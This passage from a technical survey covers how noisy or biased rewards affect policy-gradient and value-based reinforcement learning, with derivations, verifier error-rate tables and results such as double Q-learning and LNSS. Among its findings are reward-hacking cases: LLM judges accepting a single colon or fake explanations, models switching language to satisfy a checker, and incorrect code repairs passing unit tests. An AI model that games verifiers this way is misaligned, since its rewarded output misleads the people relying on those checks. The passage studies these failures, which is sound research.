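The derivation treated $e_+$ and $e_-$ as constants. Cai and colleagues state this as an assumption, and they also assume that the flip is independent of the policy's random choices, given whether the answer is correct. They acknowledge that real verifiers can violate both assumptions, because certain phrases make a false positive more likely. When the rates depend on the run, they contribute to the gradient themselves, which produces ordinary bias.

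Cai and colleagues simulated a maths checker of this kind. It accepted 20% of wrong answers in any format, and rejected 5% of correct answers in low-risk formats and 45% in high-risk ones, such as decimals. A correct answer therefore gets an average reward of 0.95 in a low-risk format and 0.55 in a high-risk one, while a wrong answer gets 0.2. Suppose a model can use either a method that is right 60% of the time and produces fractions, a low-risk format, or one that is right 90% of the time and produces decimals. The first method gets an average reward of 0.65 and the second 0.515, so training favours the less accurate method. In the actual experiment, training on the uncorrected reward lowered a small model's average on six maths benchmarks from 20.3% to 17.6%.

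The harm is much smaller if the agent can change the format without changing the quality of its work. A model that learns to write ½ instead of 0.5 loses nothing. Gupta and Joshi describe models that switched to Chinese because the checker rejected answers in English, but this needn't make the answers worse. False positives are more dangerous because they can let a model earn the full reward without attempting the problem. In a study Gupta and Joshi cite, some language models used as judges approved a response that consisted of a single colon.

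Error rates can also vary with the question. In another study in the survey, a verifier without a reference answer rejected 49.0% of correct responses to the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% of those to the easiest quarter. All the runs in a GRPO group answer the same question, so the direction of the update within a group can still be right. But even without false positives, correct answers to hard questions lose about half their signal, and training gives more weight to questions the model already finds easy.

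### Measured error rates of verifiers

Published error rates are hard to compare because papers calculate them with different denominators. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) uses the definitions that the shrinkage formula needs, with false positives as a share of all incorrect responses and false negatives as a share of all correct ones. Many other papers report *recall*, the share of correct responses that the checker accepts, and *precision*, the share of accepted responses that are correct. Recall is $1 - e_+$, but calculating $e_-$ from precision and recall also requires the share of responses that are correct. A checker with a recall of 0.86 and a precision of 0.99 accepts about 8% of incorrect responses if 90% of all responses are correct, and about 0.1% if 10% are correct.

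*From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) collected 8,000 responses to problems from four maths datasets and used GPT-4o to check whether each one matched the reference answer. Two people also checked 1,000 examples, some from a general science dataset, and agreed closely with GPT-4o (a Cohen's kappa of 0.93, where 1 is perfect agreement). The first four rows of the table cover answers from one strong model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B. The last row is a result that Gupta and Joshi cite from another study.

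| Checker | Origin of the correct labels | False-negative rate $e_+$ | False-positive rate $e_-$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three rule-based checkers, maths (Huang and colleagues) | GPT-4o | 5–22% | not reported |
| The same checkers, general science (Huang and colleagues) | GPT-4o | 42–65% | not reported |
| Six general language models as judges, maths (Huang and colleagues) | GPT-4o | 4–28% | not reported |
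| Four language models trained as judges, maths (Huang and colleagues) | GPT-4o | 1–13% | not reported |
| AceMath-7B-RM, a trained reward model (Gupta and Joshi) | Artificially corrupted wrong answers | 39.2% | 2.0% |

The rule-based checkers had a precision of about 0.98 or higher, so nearly everything they accepted was correct. Many of their false negatives came from differences in notation, as when one checker rejected 45° because the reference answer was π/4. If the error rates are constant, such a checker preserves at most 78–95% of the signal in maths and 35–58% in general science.

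Huang and colleagues also found that recall fell when stronger models answered the questions, because some of the hard problems that only strong models solve have answers that the rules can't match. A checker's error rate measured on an older model may therefore understate its error rate on a newer, stronger one.

The choice of denominator can change the conclusion. Cai and colleagues checked two verifiers on 500 maths problems. The rule-based verifier made 52 false negatives and no false positives, while the language model made 81 false negatives and 168 false positives. Gupta and Joshi list the language model's errors as 16.2% and 33.6%, which are shares of all 500 answers. The shrinkage formula needs the share of correct answers rejected and the share of incorrect answers accepted. For the language model, these two rates add up to at least 0.96, however many of the 500 answers were correct.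 In the most favourable case, with 205 correct answers, the rates are 40% and 57%, which leaves less than 4% of the signal, whereas the listed percentages would leave half.

False-positive rates also depend heavily on which wrong answers the tester tries. Huang and colleagues replaced the answers to 471 problems with 13 kinds of nonsense or trickery, such as empty symbols, gibberish and sentences claiming that the answer is correct. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small general model, accepted 44.4% of the empty symbols and 77.9% of one kind of fake explanation. xVerify-3B-Ia, which was trained to give a verdict without writing out any reasoning, accepted at most 1.1% in each of the six main categories. Gupta and Joshi report a similar test of larger judges using single symbols and stock opening phrases, with average false-positive rates of 80.6% for Llama-3-70B and 14.6% for GPT-4o. These rates are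 for answers designed to fool the judge, so they don't affect training if the model never produces such answers, but a model that starts producing them is rewarded when the judge accepts them.

Unit tests for software are vulnerable too. In one study in the survey, an automated attacker that could revise its attempts found at least one known-incorrect repair that passed the tests for 28.5% of a sample of SWE-bench Verified tasks. This figure doesn't measure how often an ordinary wrong repair would pass.

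Nearly all of these numbers come from fixed collections of answers, but a model's answers keep changing during training. Gupta and Joshi cite a verifier that rejected 68% of the wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% of those from a stronger one. This test was also done outside training. The verifier had no reference answer to compare with, so the decline may be smaller for checkers that have one.

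### Exact scores for the wrong goal

A verifier can make no errors and still reward the wrong thing. In Lean, a programming language for mathematical proofs, a small core program checks that each proof establishes the formal statement, but somebody had to translate the original problem into that statement. Gupta and Joshi describe an audit of five benchmarks in which some of the formal statements were vacuous, so proving them showed nothing, and others were impossible to prove.

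The delivery robot has the same problem if the operator's rule doesn't mention throwing. With a perfect clock and camera, a thrown parcel that lands intact gets exactly the score the rule prescribes. The difference between that score and the one the operator would have wanted acts as $b(\tau)$ in Proposition 2, so more episodes won't remove it. A better camera fixes ordinary bias caused by a bad camera, but here the operator has to rewrite the rule.

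An experiment in the survey shows the two problems separately. The researchers trained a model on medical questions, and a language model judged its answers against a *rubric*, a list of criteria for a good answer. With a weak judge, the share of newly credited criteria that the answer didn't meet rose from 39% to 65% during training. With a strong judge there was no such rise. But when other judges compared the answers without the rubric, they still preferred the model from before training on 78.4% of the questions. The strong judge applied the criteria more accurately, but the criteria were incomplete or wrong.

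The measured error rates depend on what the researchers took as the goal. Gupta and Joshi point out that if the goal is valid reasoning, a correct answer reached through faulty steps is a false positive. Huang and colleagues asked GPT-4o only whether the final answer matched the reference, so such a response counts as correct in their data.

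## How noise adds up when credit comes from the whole return

The number of extra episodes needed to average out reward noise depends on how the noise enters the score. In credit assignment, saying that noise "accumulates" can mean that many separate errors add up in the return, or that one error spreads to many actions.

Suppose the operator's rule adds up 100 readings from the jolt sensor, each with an independent error of standard deviation σ. The variances add, so the total has an error variance of 100σ² and a standard deviation of 10σ. The standard deviation is 10σ rather than 100σ because readings that are too high partly offset readings that are too low. This effect, called *summing*, happens in the score itself, before the algorithm assigns any credit.

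Suppose instead that a recipient in a bad mood takes 0.1 off the rating, and that this is the only error in the episode. REINFORCE multiplies every score vector by the same rating, so each of the 100 actions gets 0.1 less credit than it deserved. This is *copying*, in which the error reaches every action without growing. Its effect on the gradient depends on whether the 100 score vectors point in the same direction.

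### Why copied errors partly cancel

Write $X_t = \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$ for the score vector at step $t$, and let $C = \mathbb{E}\lVert X_t \rVert^2$ be its mean squared length, which for simplicity is the same at every step. A single error $\eta$ in the final score adds this to the gradient estimate:

$$\eta \sum_{t=1}^{H} X_t$$

In any state, the score vector averages to zero over the policy's choices, which is also the reason that baselines are harmless. So $X_t$ averages to zero whatever happened earlier in the episode, and for any earlier step $j$

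$$\mathbb{E}[X_j^\top X_t] = \mathbb{E}\big[X_j^\top\, \mathbb{E}[X_t \mid s_1, a_1, \ldots, s_t]\big] = 0$$

Score vectors at different steps are therefore uncorrelated, even if the actions depend heavily on one another. In the squared length of the sum, all the cross terms average to zero and only the squares remain:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big\lVert \sum_{t=1}^{H} X_t \Big\rVert^2 = \sum_{t=1}^{H} \mathbb{E}\lVert X_t \rVert^2 = CH$$

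Wei and colleagues base their analysis of gradient variance on this calculation. For $H = 100$ and $C = 1$, the sum has a typical length of 10. Someone who takes 100 one-metre steps in random directions likewise ends up about 10 metres from the start. If all the score vectors pointed the same way, the sum would have length 100, and its squared length would be 10,000 instead of 100.

### The noise in a 100-step episode

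Assume the noise is independent of what the robot did and there is no discounting. If the final score contains one error of variance $\sigma^2$, the noise in the gradient has variance $C\sigma^2 H$.

If the rule instead sums $H$ noisy readings and gives the total as the reward at the end, the error in that total has variance $H\sigma^2$. The same error still multiplies every score vector, so the variance it adds to the gradient is $H\sigma^2 \times CH = C\sigma^2 H^2$.

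The algorithm can do better if it receives each noisy reading as a step reward. It can then weight each action by the return $G_t$, often called the *reward-to-go*, which leaves out errors from earlier steps. Swapping the order of summation shows which actions each error reaches:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{H} X_t \sum_{k=t}^{H} \eta_k = \sum_{k=1}^{H} \eta_k \sum_{t=1}^{k} X_t$$

The error at step $k$ affects the credit for only the first $k$ actions, and the sum of their score vectors has mean squared length $Ck$. Adding the contributions from all the errors gives $C\sigma^2(1 + 2 + \cdots + H) = C\sigma^2 H(H+1)/2$.

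| Noise in the reward | Variance it adds to the gradient | $H = 10$ | $H = 100$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| One error in the final score | $C\sigma^2 H$ | 10 | 100 |
| A new error at every step, with reward-to-go | $C\sigma^2 H(H+1)/2$ | 55 | 5,050 |
| A new error at every step, with the sum paid at the end | $C\sigma^2 H^2$ | 100 | 10,000 |
| The same error at every step, with the sum paid at the end | $C\sigma^2 H^3$ | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |

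The last two columns are for one episode with $C = \sigma = 1$. Averaging over $K$ episodes divides every figure by $K$, so a noise variance of 10,000 takes 100 times as many episodes to average out as a variance of 100.

The last row describes a jolt sensor that somebody refits slightly differently before every trip, so every reading on a trip has the same error. The errors still average to zero over many trips, but they can't cancel within a trip, so their sum has a variance of $H^2\sigma^2$.

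In the table's first row, σ is the error in the whole end-of-episode score, while in the other rows it is the error in one reading. The table therefore doesn't show that an end-of-episode score is less noisy than step rewards. If the recipient's rating is 10 times as noisy as one reading, its error variance is 100 and it adds 10,000 to the gradient variance, the same amount as the summed readings.

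The error in the final number therefore matters for a hand-written score. Summing many noisy measurements increases that error with every step, while rating the finished delivery may not. Dividing the sum by 100 to get an average doesn't help, because it shrinks the error and the differences between good and bad runs by the same factor.

### A bound for discounted step rewards

Timor and colleagues give a general bound for noisy step rewards in their Theorem 2. For $K$ episodes and a discount factor $\gamma$ below 1, the variance of the estimate satisfies

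$$\operatorname{Var}[\hat{g}] \leq \operatorname{Var}[\hat{g}]_{\text{no noise}} + \frac{\sigma^2 H W^2}{K(1-\gamma)^2}$$

where $W^2$ is the mean, over episodes, of the squared length of the longest score vector in the episode. The theorem assumes that $W^2$ is finite and that the errors are independent of one another, with mean zero and the same finite variance σ². It also assumes that each error is independent of the states and actions up to that step.

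The proof uses a stronger version of the last assumption, in which the errors are independent of the whole trajectory, including later actions. That version fails if the robot sees its own jolt readings and slows down after a high one, because a false reading then changes its later actions. A rating that arrives after the robot has stopped can't affect its actions in that episode.

With discounting, the error at step $k$ reaches the action at step $t$ with weight $\gamma^{k-t}$. Because the score vectors are uncorrelated, the exact noise variance is

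$$\frac{C\sigma^2}{K} \sum_{k=1}^{H} \frac{1 - \gamma^{2k}}{1 - \gamma^2}$$

For $H = 100$, $\gamma = 0.99$, $K = 1$ and $C = \sigma = 1$, this is about 2,880. Since $W^2$ can't be smaller than $C$, the bound gives at least 1,000,000, which is about 350 times too large.

Most of the gap comes from a step in the proof that adds up the lengths of the score vectors as if they all pointed the same way. If they did, the variance would be about 171,000. The rest comes from replacing a discounted sum of at most 100 terms with an infinite one. Because $K$ is in the denominator, an operator can increase precision by running more episodes as well as by scoring more carefully. But the bound can't be used to estimate how many episodes a particular task needs. As $\gamma$ approaches 1, the bound goes to infinity, while the exact value rises only to 5,050.

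The theorem also states that the estimate is unbiased. The errors don't change the estimator's average, but with or without noise, that average generally differs from the exact gradient of the discounted return when $\gamma$ is below 1. This is because the term for step $t$ in the exact gradient has an extra factor of $\gamma^t$, counting from $t = 0$, which Timor and colleagues omit from their printed estimator. Including the factor would also lower the noise variance in the example from about 2,880 to about 1,510.

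When the robot receives a single score at the end, discounting with $\gamma = 0.99$ reduces the noise variance caused by one terminal error from 100 to about 44. But the robot's first action then receives only 37% of the score as well as 37% of the error, so its credit is as unreliable as before.

### Bounded scores and accumulated rewards

Wei and colleagues bound the total variance of the gradient estimate, which includes variance from both the true score and any error in it. For a score between 0 and 1, their Proposition 1 shows that this variance is at most $CH$. The variance is no larger than the mean of $R(\tau)^2 \lVert \sum_t X_t \rVert^2$, which is at most $CH$ because $R(\tau)^2$ is at most 1.

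If the agent can instead receive up to $r_{\max}$ at every step, the return can reach $H r_{\max}$. Squaring the return contributes a factor of $H^2$, and the sum of the score vectors contributes another factor of $H$, so the bound becomes $C r_{\max}^2 H^3$. Wei and colleagues note that this matches bounds from earlier work.

The cubic bound covers the worst case, in which all the step rewards in an episode are high or low together, as with the refitted jolt sensor. Independent errors partly cancel, so they add only $C\sigma^2 H^2$.

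A pass-or-fail verifier stays within the linear bound even when it is wrong, because a flipped outcome is still 0 or 1. This limits the variance but does not reduce the bias that flips can cause.

Older analyses could overstate the effect of the horizon. In *Ranking Policy Gradient* (Lin and Zhou, 2019), the variance bound for each gradient component grows with $H^2$ even if the total return has a fixed maximum. Treating the score vectors as if they all pointed the same way gives the same $H^2$. At 100 steps, this factor is 100 times the horizon factor in Proposition 1.

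The linear bound applies to the plain Monte Carlo estimate, with or without a fixed baseline between 0 and 1. It doesn't cover GRPO's group mean, PPO's bootstrapped advantages, or averaging over the tokens of responses that differ in length. $C$ depends on the task, because a policy that controls more joints usually has longer score vectors. Wei and colleagues measured a $C$ 2.5 to 8 times as large for HalfCheetah, which has six action dimensions, as for the pendulum, which has one.

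### Variance from the robot's other choices

Even with an exact score, the credit for choosing a lift at step 12 is noisy, because the return also reflects the 88 later decisions.

Hilton, Tang and Schulman (2023), in *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning*, isolated this effect with a task in which later rewards had nothing to do with earlier actions. The agent saw a random handwritten digit at each step and received 1 for labelling it correctly. The sensible way to assign credit is to give each label its own reward only. Hilton and colleagues instead made the algorithm credit each label with later rewards too, discounted by $\gamma = 1 - 2/(h+1)$, where $h$ is an artificial horizon length. They derived an approximate covariance matrix for the gradient:

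$$\Sigma + \Pi\left(h + \frac{1}{h} - 2\right)$$

$\Sigma$ is the part inherent in the task and $\Pi$ is the part due to imperfect credit assignment. Neither depends on $h$. The expression in brackets comes from the discounting. An action receives the reward from $j$ steps later with weight $\gamma^j$, and the squares of these weights over all $j \ge 1$ sum to $(h + 1/h - 2)/4$. This sum is zero at $h = 1$, where each label gets only its own reward, and grows almost linearly for large $h$.

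The number of steps the agent needed to reach 99% accuracy also grew roughly linearly with $h$, which Hilton and colleagues varied from 1 to 256. The fit was worse for short horizons and large models, and at very short horizons the number of steps fell as $h$ rose. The growth is linear, rather than quadratic as in the reward-to-go row of the table, because they counted steps instead of episodes. A 100-step episode contains 10 times as many actions as a 10-step one, and its noise variance per action is about 10 times as large.

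In most tasks, an action does affect what happens later. Li (2025), in *The Variance of Thought*, analyses this case for language models, where the next state is simply the text so far plus the new token. Li defines the *policy variance* of a state as the variance of $Q^\pi(s,a)$ over the actions the policy might choose there. It is large where the choice matters and zero where all the options are equally good. If the environment is deterministic and the only reward comes at the end, the variance of the score, starting from a given state, is the sum of the average policy variances at all the steps:

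$$\operatorname{Var}[R(\tau)] = \sum_{t=1}^{H} \mathbb{E}\big[\operatorname{Var}_{a \sim \pi}[Q^\pi(s_t, a)]\big]$$

Chance events in an office building, such as a crowded lift, add another term at each step. Li argues that the return variance at a state also measures how much the decision there matters, so researchers shouldn't treat all of it as noise to suppress. Random error in the score isn't useful in this way.

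The formula also limits how much the average decision can be worth. A score between 0 and 1 has a variance of at most 0.25. If 100 decisions contribute equally, each has a policy variance of at most 0.0025, so a typical advantage is at most 0.05. A rating error with a standard deviation of 0.1 is twice as large.

The same error is much smaller relative to the variation already in the return. With the average score as the baseline, the variance of the estimate is roughly $CH(\operatorname{Var}[R] + \sigma^2)$, if the spread of the scores doesn't depend much on the length of the summed score vectors. The horizon $H$ multiplies both terms, so it doesn't affect the percentage increase in episodes needed because of the error. For a score that passes half the runs at random, the variance is 0.25, and an error variance of 0.01 adds only 4% to the number of episodes needed, whether they last 10 steps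 or 1,000.

As the robot becomes more consistent, the rating error increases the number of episodes it needs by a larger factor. Early in training, its true scores might have a standard deviation of 0.14, or a variance of about 0.02, and it then needs about 50% more episodes than it would with exact scores. If the standard deviation later falls to 0.02, the variance is 0.0004, and the robot needs about 26 times as many episodes as it would with exact scores.

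### When the signal grows too

The difficulty of learning depends on the noise variance divided by the squared length of the true gradient. The higher variance of long episodes doesn't necessarily make learning harder, because the true gradient may grow too.

To make the comparison exact, suppose the robot passes $H$ junctions, each with one correct turn and one incorrect turn. A single parameter controls every choice, and the robot currently chooses correctly half the time. If we scale the parameter so that the score vector is +1 for a correct turn and −1 for an incorrect one, then $C = 1$.

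If the score counts the correct turns, each of the $H$ junctions adds 0.5 to the gradient, so the squared gradient is $H^2/4$. It rises from 25 at 10 junctions to 2,500 at 100. If each junction also adds an independent error with σ = 1 to the score, the noise rises from 100 to 10,000. The ratio of noise to squared gradient is 4 in both cases, so the longer episode is no harder to learn from. If the whole count contains only one error of that size, the ratio falls from 0.4 to 0.04, and the longer episode is easier to learn from.

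If the score is instead the *share* of correct turns, which lies between 0 and 1, the gradient stays at 0.5 however many junctions there are, because each turn counts for less as junctions are added. With one rating error of standard deviation 0.1, the noise variance rises from 0.1 at 10 junctions to 1 at 100, and its ratio to the squared gradient rises from 0.4 to 4.

A bounded score can do better than this, but not without limit. Combining the policy gradient formula with the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

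$$\lVert \nabla J \rVert^2 \leq \operatorname{Var}[R(\tau)]\; CH \leq \frac{CH}{4}$$

The squared gradient therefore grows, at best, as fast as the noise from one terminal error. This happens, for example, if the robot passes whenever more than half its turns are correct. A single turn then matters only when the others are split evenly between right and wrong, and the chance of that falls slowly as the number of turns grows. With the same rating error, the ratio is about 0.06 at both 11 and 101 junctions.

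The signal most clearly fails to grow when the extra steps don't affect the score. If the lift is the only choice that matters, 99 corridor steps leave the useful part of the gradient unchanged but multiply the noise variance by 100, because each of those steps receives the same error.

The signal can also shrink, as Li shows for tasks in which a single mistake ruins the result. Let $p$ be the probability that the robot chooses the right lift, and $P$ the probability that everything afterwards goes well. A run that took the right lift gives an estimate of that choice's advantage, and the ratio of the advantage to the standard deviation of the estimate is

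$$(1-p)\sqrt{\frac{P}{1-P}}$$

Say $p$ is 0.5 and each of the 88 remaining steps succeeds with probability 0.95. Then $P$ is about 0.011, and it takes about 360 runs with the right lift to bring the ratio up to 1. With 44 remaining steps it takes about 34, so doubling the number of remaining steps multiplies the runs needed by more than 10. If each step succeeds with probability 0.99, 88 steps take only about 6 runs. Runs with the wrong lift always score 0, so an exact score measures that failure without noise, but a noisy rating would add noise to those runs too.

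Wei and colleagues measured variance relative to signal on their pendulum and HalfCheetah tasks, using Dr. GRPO's estimator, a score rescaled to between 0 and 1, and no reward error. Their *noise scale* is the variance from one episode divided by the squared length of the average gradient estimate. If an unbiased estimator has a noise scale of 4,000, a batch of 4,000 episodes gives an estimate whose cosine similarity with the true gradient is about 0.7 on average, where 1 means the same direction.

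When episodes became 40 times as long, going from 5 steps to 200, the noise scale became 41 times as large on the pendulum (from 13 to 533) and 28 times as large on HalfCheetah (from 144 to 4,032). The squared gradient also grew, as the objection predicts, but the variance grew faster. An error of variance σ² in the final score would add $C\sigma^2 H$ to that variance.

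## How noise passes through learned value estimates

REINFORCE uses each score only in the episode that produced it, and copies the score's error to all 100 of the robot's actions. A method with a critic also stores a small part of each score in the critic's predictions, so an error in one score affects the credit in many later episodes, but by much less in each.

### One bad rating, followed backwards

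Take the simplest critic again, a table of values for a robot that always follows the same route, without discounting. As the robot leaves a state, the critic moves its prediction a fraction $\alpha$, the *step size*, of the way to the target:

$$V(s) \leftarrow V(s) + \alpha\,[\,r + V(s') - V(s)\,]$$

Suppose all the predictions have settled at the correct value of 0.7, $\alpha$ is 0.1, and a recipient in a bad mood gives a rating of 0.6. At the last step the target is the rating, so $V(s_{100})$ falls to 0.69. The robot has already left the other states, so their values don't change until the next episode, when the target for $s_{99}$ is 0.69 and $V(s_{99})$ falls by 0.001. A correct rating at the end of that episode raises $V(s_{100})$ to 0.691. $V(s_{99})$ keeps falling because its target is still too low, and its error peaks at about 0.004 nine or ten episodes after the bad rating. The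 dip then moves towards the start of the route, becoming shallower and longer at each earlier state.

Now suppose every rating has an independent error of variance $\sigma^2$. Each update keeps a fraction $1-\alpha$ of the old error in $V(s_{100})$ and adds a fraction $\alpha$ of the new one. Once the error variance $v$ has settled, it satisfies

$$v = (1-\alpha)^2 v + \alpha^2 \sigma^2, \qquad \text{so} \qquad v = \frac{\alpha\,\sigma^2}{2-\alpha}$$

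With $\alpha = 0.1$ this is about $0.053\sigma^2$, which is as precise as a plain average of 19 ratings. With $\alpha = 0.01$ it is about $0.005\sigma^2$, equivalent to 199 ratings. But with the smaller step size the critic takes 69 episodes to halve an error in $V(s_{100})$, compared with 7 for the larger one.

Each earlier state smooths the ratings again. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the error variance is about $0.026\sigma^2$ at $s_{99}$ and only $0.003\sigma^2$ at $s_1$. The smoothing also delays real changes in the score, which take about 1,000 episodes on average to reach $s_1$.

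The noise in a single final rating therefore doesn't accumulate as it passes back through the table, though noise that enters at every step does so slowly. If each of 100 jolt readings has its own error of variance $\sigma^2$, the error variance of $V(s_1)$ is about $0.6\sigma^2$, or 11 times that of $V(s_{100})$. By comparison, the sum of the readings from a single trip has an error variance of $100\sigma^2$.

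The critic also changes which actions are penalized for a low score. In the episode with the bad rating, the target differs from the prediction by −0.1 at the last step and by zero at the other 99. With one-step TD, the rating error therefore affects the credit of one action instead of 100, and adds $C\sigma^2$ to the variance of the gradient instead of $100C\sigma^2$, ignoring the small errors already in the predictions. One-step TD also delays the effect of correct scores on earlier actions. If the robot takes the wrong lift at step 12, that choice isn't penalized until the critic has learned that the resulting state is worth less.

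These figures apply to value estimates stored in a table. A neural network shares parameters between states, so updating one prediction also changes others, and the errors may not fade as regularly.

### Why a maximum turns noise into bias

The critic described so far predicts the value of the robot's current policy, and errors that average to zero in its targets still average to zero in its predictions. *Q-learning*, a widely used algorithm, instead learns the value of the best possible policy. It stores an estimate $Q(s,a)$ for each action and moves it towards the target

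$$r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a')$$

The maximum picks whichever estimate is highest, and an estimate is more likely to be the highest if its error is positive. Thrun and Schwartz (1993), in *Issues in Using Function Approximation for Reinforcement Learning*, calculated the effect for $n$ equally good actions with independent errors spread evenly between $-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$. On average, the target is too high by

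$$\gamma\,\varepsilon\,\frac{n-1}{n+1}$$

Suppose the robot can put the parcel down in ten places, all worth 0.7, and the estimates have independent Gaussian errors. Measured in standard deviations, the probability that all ten errors are below $x$ is $\Phi(x)^{10}$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The average of the largest error is then

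$$\int_{-\infty}^{\infty} x\, \frac{d}{dx}\Phi(x)^{10}\, dx \approx 1.54$$

If the ratings have an error of standard deviation 0.1 and $\alpha$ is 0.1, each estimate has an error of standard deviation 0.023. The maximum is then about 0.035 too high, so the target for step 99 is 0.735 on average instead of 0.7, even though the ratings are unbiased.

Each earlier state with several similar actions can add its own overestimate to the one carried back from later states. *Double Q-learning for Value-based* (2025) describes this as a positive feedback loop, in which overestimated values raise the targets of other estimates. Underestimates spread less, according to *On the Estimation Bias in Double Q-Learning*, because greedy action selection tends not to choose underestimated actions.

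The bias is largest when all the actions are equally good, and it disappears when the best action is so much better that the errors can't make another action look best. Thrun and Schwartz therefore expected a large bias in navigation, where many movements lead to places of similar value, and a small one in games, where few moves are good.

If every value were too high by the same amount, the agent would still choose the same actions, but uneven overestimates can change its choices, particularly on long routes. With discounting, the values should rise towards the goal, but far from it the difference between neighbouring states is tiny. In a worst-case analysis of a 100-step route with ten actions and a reward of 1 at the end, Thrun and Schwartz calculate that Q-learning is expected to fail if $\varepsilon$ exceeds about 0.0046, whatever the discount factor. They also trained a simulated robot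 with several kinds of function approximator. With one of them, the learned values were often too high by 10 or more, although the largest possible reward was 1.

Random rewards alone can cause overestimation, without the function approximator errors that Thrun and Schwartz blamed. Van Hasselt (2010), in *Double Q-learning*, tested this on roulette, with 170 possible bets and an option to walk away for \$0. A \$1 bet loses 5.3 cents on average, so walking away is the best choice. After 100,000 updates of every action, with a step size of 1 divided by the number of updates so far, Q-learning valued every bet at between \$22.63 and \$22.67. The values were so close because all bets lead back to the same state, so their estimates include the same inflated maximum. With a step size that shrank more slowly, the values were still between \$9.58 and \$9.64.

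These overestimates eventually disappear in tabular Q-learning if the step size shrinks suitably and the agent tries every action infinitely often, because the estimates then converge to the correct values. With a constant step size, the estimates keep fluctuating, so the bias remains.

### Double estimation

Van Hasselt's remedy is to keep two tables, $Q^A$ and $Q^B$, and train them on separate experiences. To update $Q^A$, the algorithm uses $Q^A$ to choose the best-looking next action but takes that action's value from $Q^B$:

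$$r + \gamma\, Q^B\big(s', \arg\max_{a'} Q^A(s', a')\big)$$

The errors in $Q^B$ did not affect the choice, so they still average to zero. The overestimate therefore disappears for the ten equally good places to put down a parcel. In the roulette experiment, double Q-learning converged much faster than Q-learning.

When the actions differ in value, double estimation tends to underestimate. Suppose one route is worth 0.7 and another 0.6, and each table's estimates have Gaussian errors with a standard deviation of 0.1. $Q^A$ picks the worse route 24% of the time, so the average target is 0.676, which is 0.024 too low. A single table trained on all the data would have errors with a standard deviation of about 0.071, and its maximum would be 0.008 too high on average, a third of the size of the double-estimation bias.

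Van Hasselt acknowledges that the method isn't a full solution. *Interleaved Q-Learning with Partially Coupled Training Process*, by He and Guo, states that no estimator of the largest expected value is unbiased unless the distributions are known in advance. It proposes an estimator whose bias lies between those of the single and double estimators.

Double estimation also does not correct bias in the rule itself. If the operator's rule gives too much reward for deliveries through the lobby, both tables learn the same excess.

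### A dial between the return and the critic

Between the full return and a one-step target lies the *n-step return*, which adds up the next $n$ observed rewards and uses the critic's prediction for everything after that. Subtracting the prediction for the current state gives an estimate of the advantage:

$$\hat{A}_t^{(n)} = \sum_{k=0}^{n-1} \gamma^k r_{t+k} + \gamma^n V(s_{t+n}) - V(s_t)$$

If the only reward comes at the end and $\gamma = 1$, the $n$-step advantage estimate is $V(s_{t+n}) - V(s_t)$ for all but the last $n$ actions. An error in the rating therefore directly affects the estimates for only the last $n$ actions, and adds $Cn\sigma^2$ to the variance of the gradient instead of $CH\sigma^2$.

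*Generalized advantage estimation* (GAE), which PPO uses, mixes the estimates for all values of $n$. The weights shrink by a factor of $\lambda$ for each extra step, and the estimate based on the full return gets whatever weight is left. The observed score then enters the credit for step $t$ with weight $\lambda^{H-t}$. For a 100-step episode with $\gamma = 1$, a rating error has these effects, leaving aside the errors stored in the critic:

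| $\lambda$ | Variance added to the gradient, in units of $C\sigma^2$ | Weight of the observed score at step 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0% |
| 0.95 | 10 | 0.6% |
| 0.99 | 44 | 37% |
| 1 | 100 | 100% |

Discounting with $\gamma = 0.99$ weakens the noise and the score by the same amounts as GAE with $\lambda = 0.99$, but GAE replaces the lost part of the score with the critic's predictions. If those predictions are good, the first action still gets about the right credit.

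If the critic's predictions are wrong, the gradient is biased, and running more episodes with the same critic won't correct it. Further training may improve the critic. But if the operator's rule is biased, a better critic only predicts the wrong score more accurately, and no choice of $\lambda$ removes the error. Real rewards can, however, correct overestimates caused by taking a maximum, so Thrun and Schwartz recommended a $\lambda$ above zero.

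### Averaging the next 100 rewards

When the reward at every step is noisy, a longer $n$-step return adds up more errors. Zhong, Wu and Si (2023), in *A Long N-step Surrogate Stage Reward for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, replace each reward with a weighted average of the next $N$ rewards, which they call the *long N-step surrogate stage reward* (LNSS):

$$r'_k = \frac{\sum_{t=k}^{k+N-1} \gamma^{t-k} r_t}{\sum_{n=0}^{N-1} \gamma^n}$$

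The critic then learns from $r'_k$ with an ordinary one-step target. If the rewards have independent errors of variance $\sigma^2$, the surrogate's error has variance $\psi\sigma^2$, where

$$\psi = \frac{1-\gamma}{1+\gamma}\cdot\frac{1+\gamma^N}{1-\gamma^N}$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$, $\psi$ is 0.20 for $N = 5$ and 0.011 for $N = 100$. It can't fall below 0.005, however large $N$ is.

Zhong and colleagues also conclude that the upper bound on the variance of the learned values shrinks by the factor $\psi$. Their proof treats each surrogate reward as uncorrelated with the value of the next state, but neighbouring surrogates share all but one of the raw rewards they average, so their errors are strongly correlated. If the errors in the raw rewards are independent along a single infinite trajectory, with $\gamma = 0.99$ and $N = 100$, the discounted sum of surrogates has 74% of the variance of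 the ordinary return once this correlation is included. That is a reduction of about a quarter, rather than the 99% implied by $\psi$.

The method nevertheless did well in their experiments. They added it to three standard algorithms for continuous control (DDPG, TD3 and D4PG) and tested it on four simulated tasks with ten random seeds each. They also added uniform noise of up to 1% or 10% of the maximum step reward. The table gives D4PG's average episode reward on two of the tasks, with $N = 100$ for LNSS.

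| Task | Reward noise | One-step target | Five-step return | LNSS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid Walk | None | 278 | 360 | 384 |
| Humanoid Walk | 1% | 211 | 11 | 248 |
| Humanoid Walk | 10% | 1 | 1 | 241 |
| Finger TurnHard | None | 337 | 414 | 812 |
| Finger TurnHard | 1% | 301 | 384 | 802 |
| Finger TurnHard | 10% | 303 | 355 | 804 |

Zhong and colleagues attribute the decline of the five-step return to accumulated noise. The results on Humanoid Walk at 1% noise fit this explanation, since only the five-step version collapsed. At 10%, the one-step version collapsed too, although it adds up no rewards. LNSS also beat the one-step version without noise on all 12 combinations of algorithm and task, so noise reduction can't be its only advantage. On one task, Fish Swim, TD3 did better with five-step returns than with LNSS when the rewards were exact (732 against 677).

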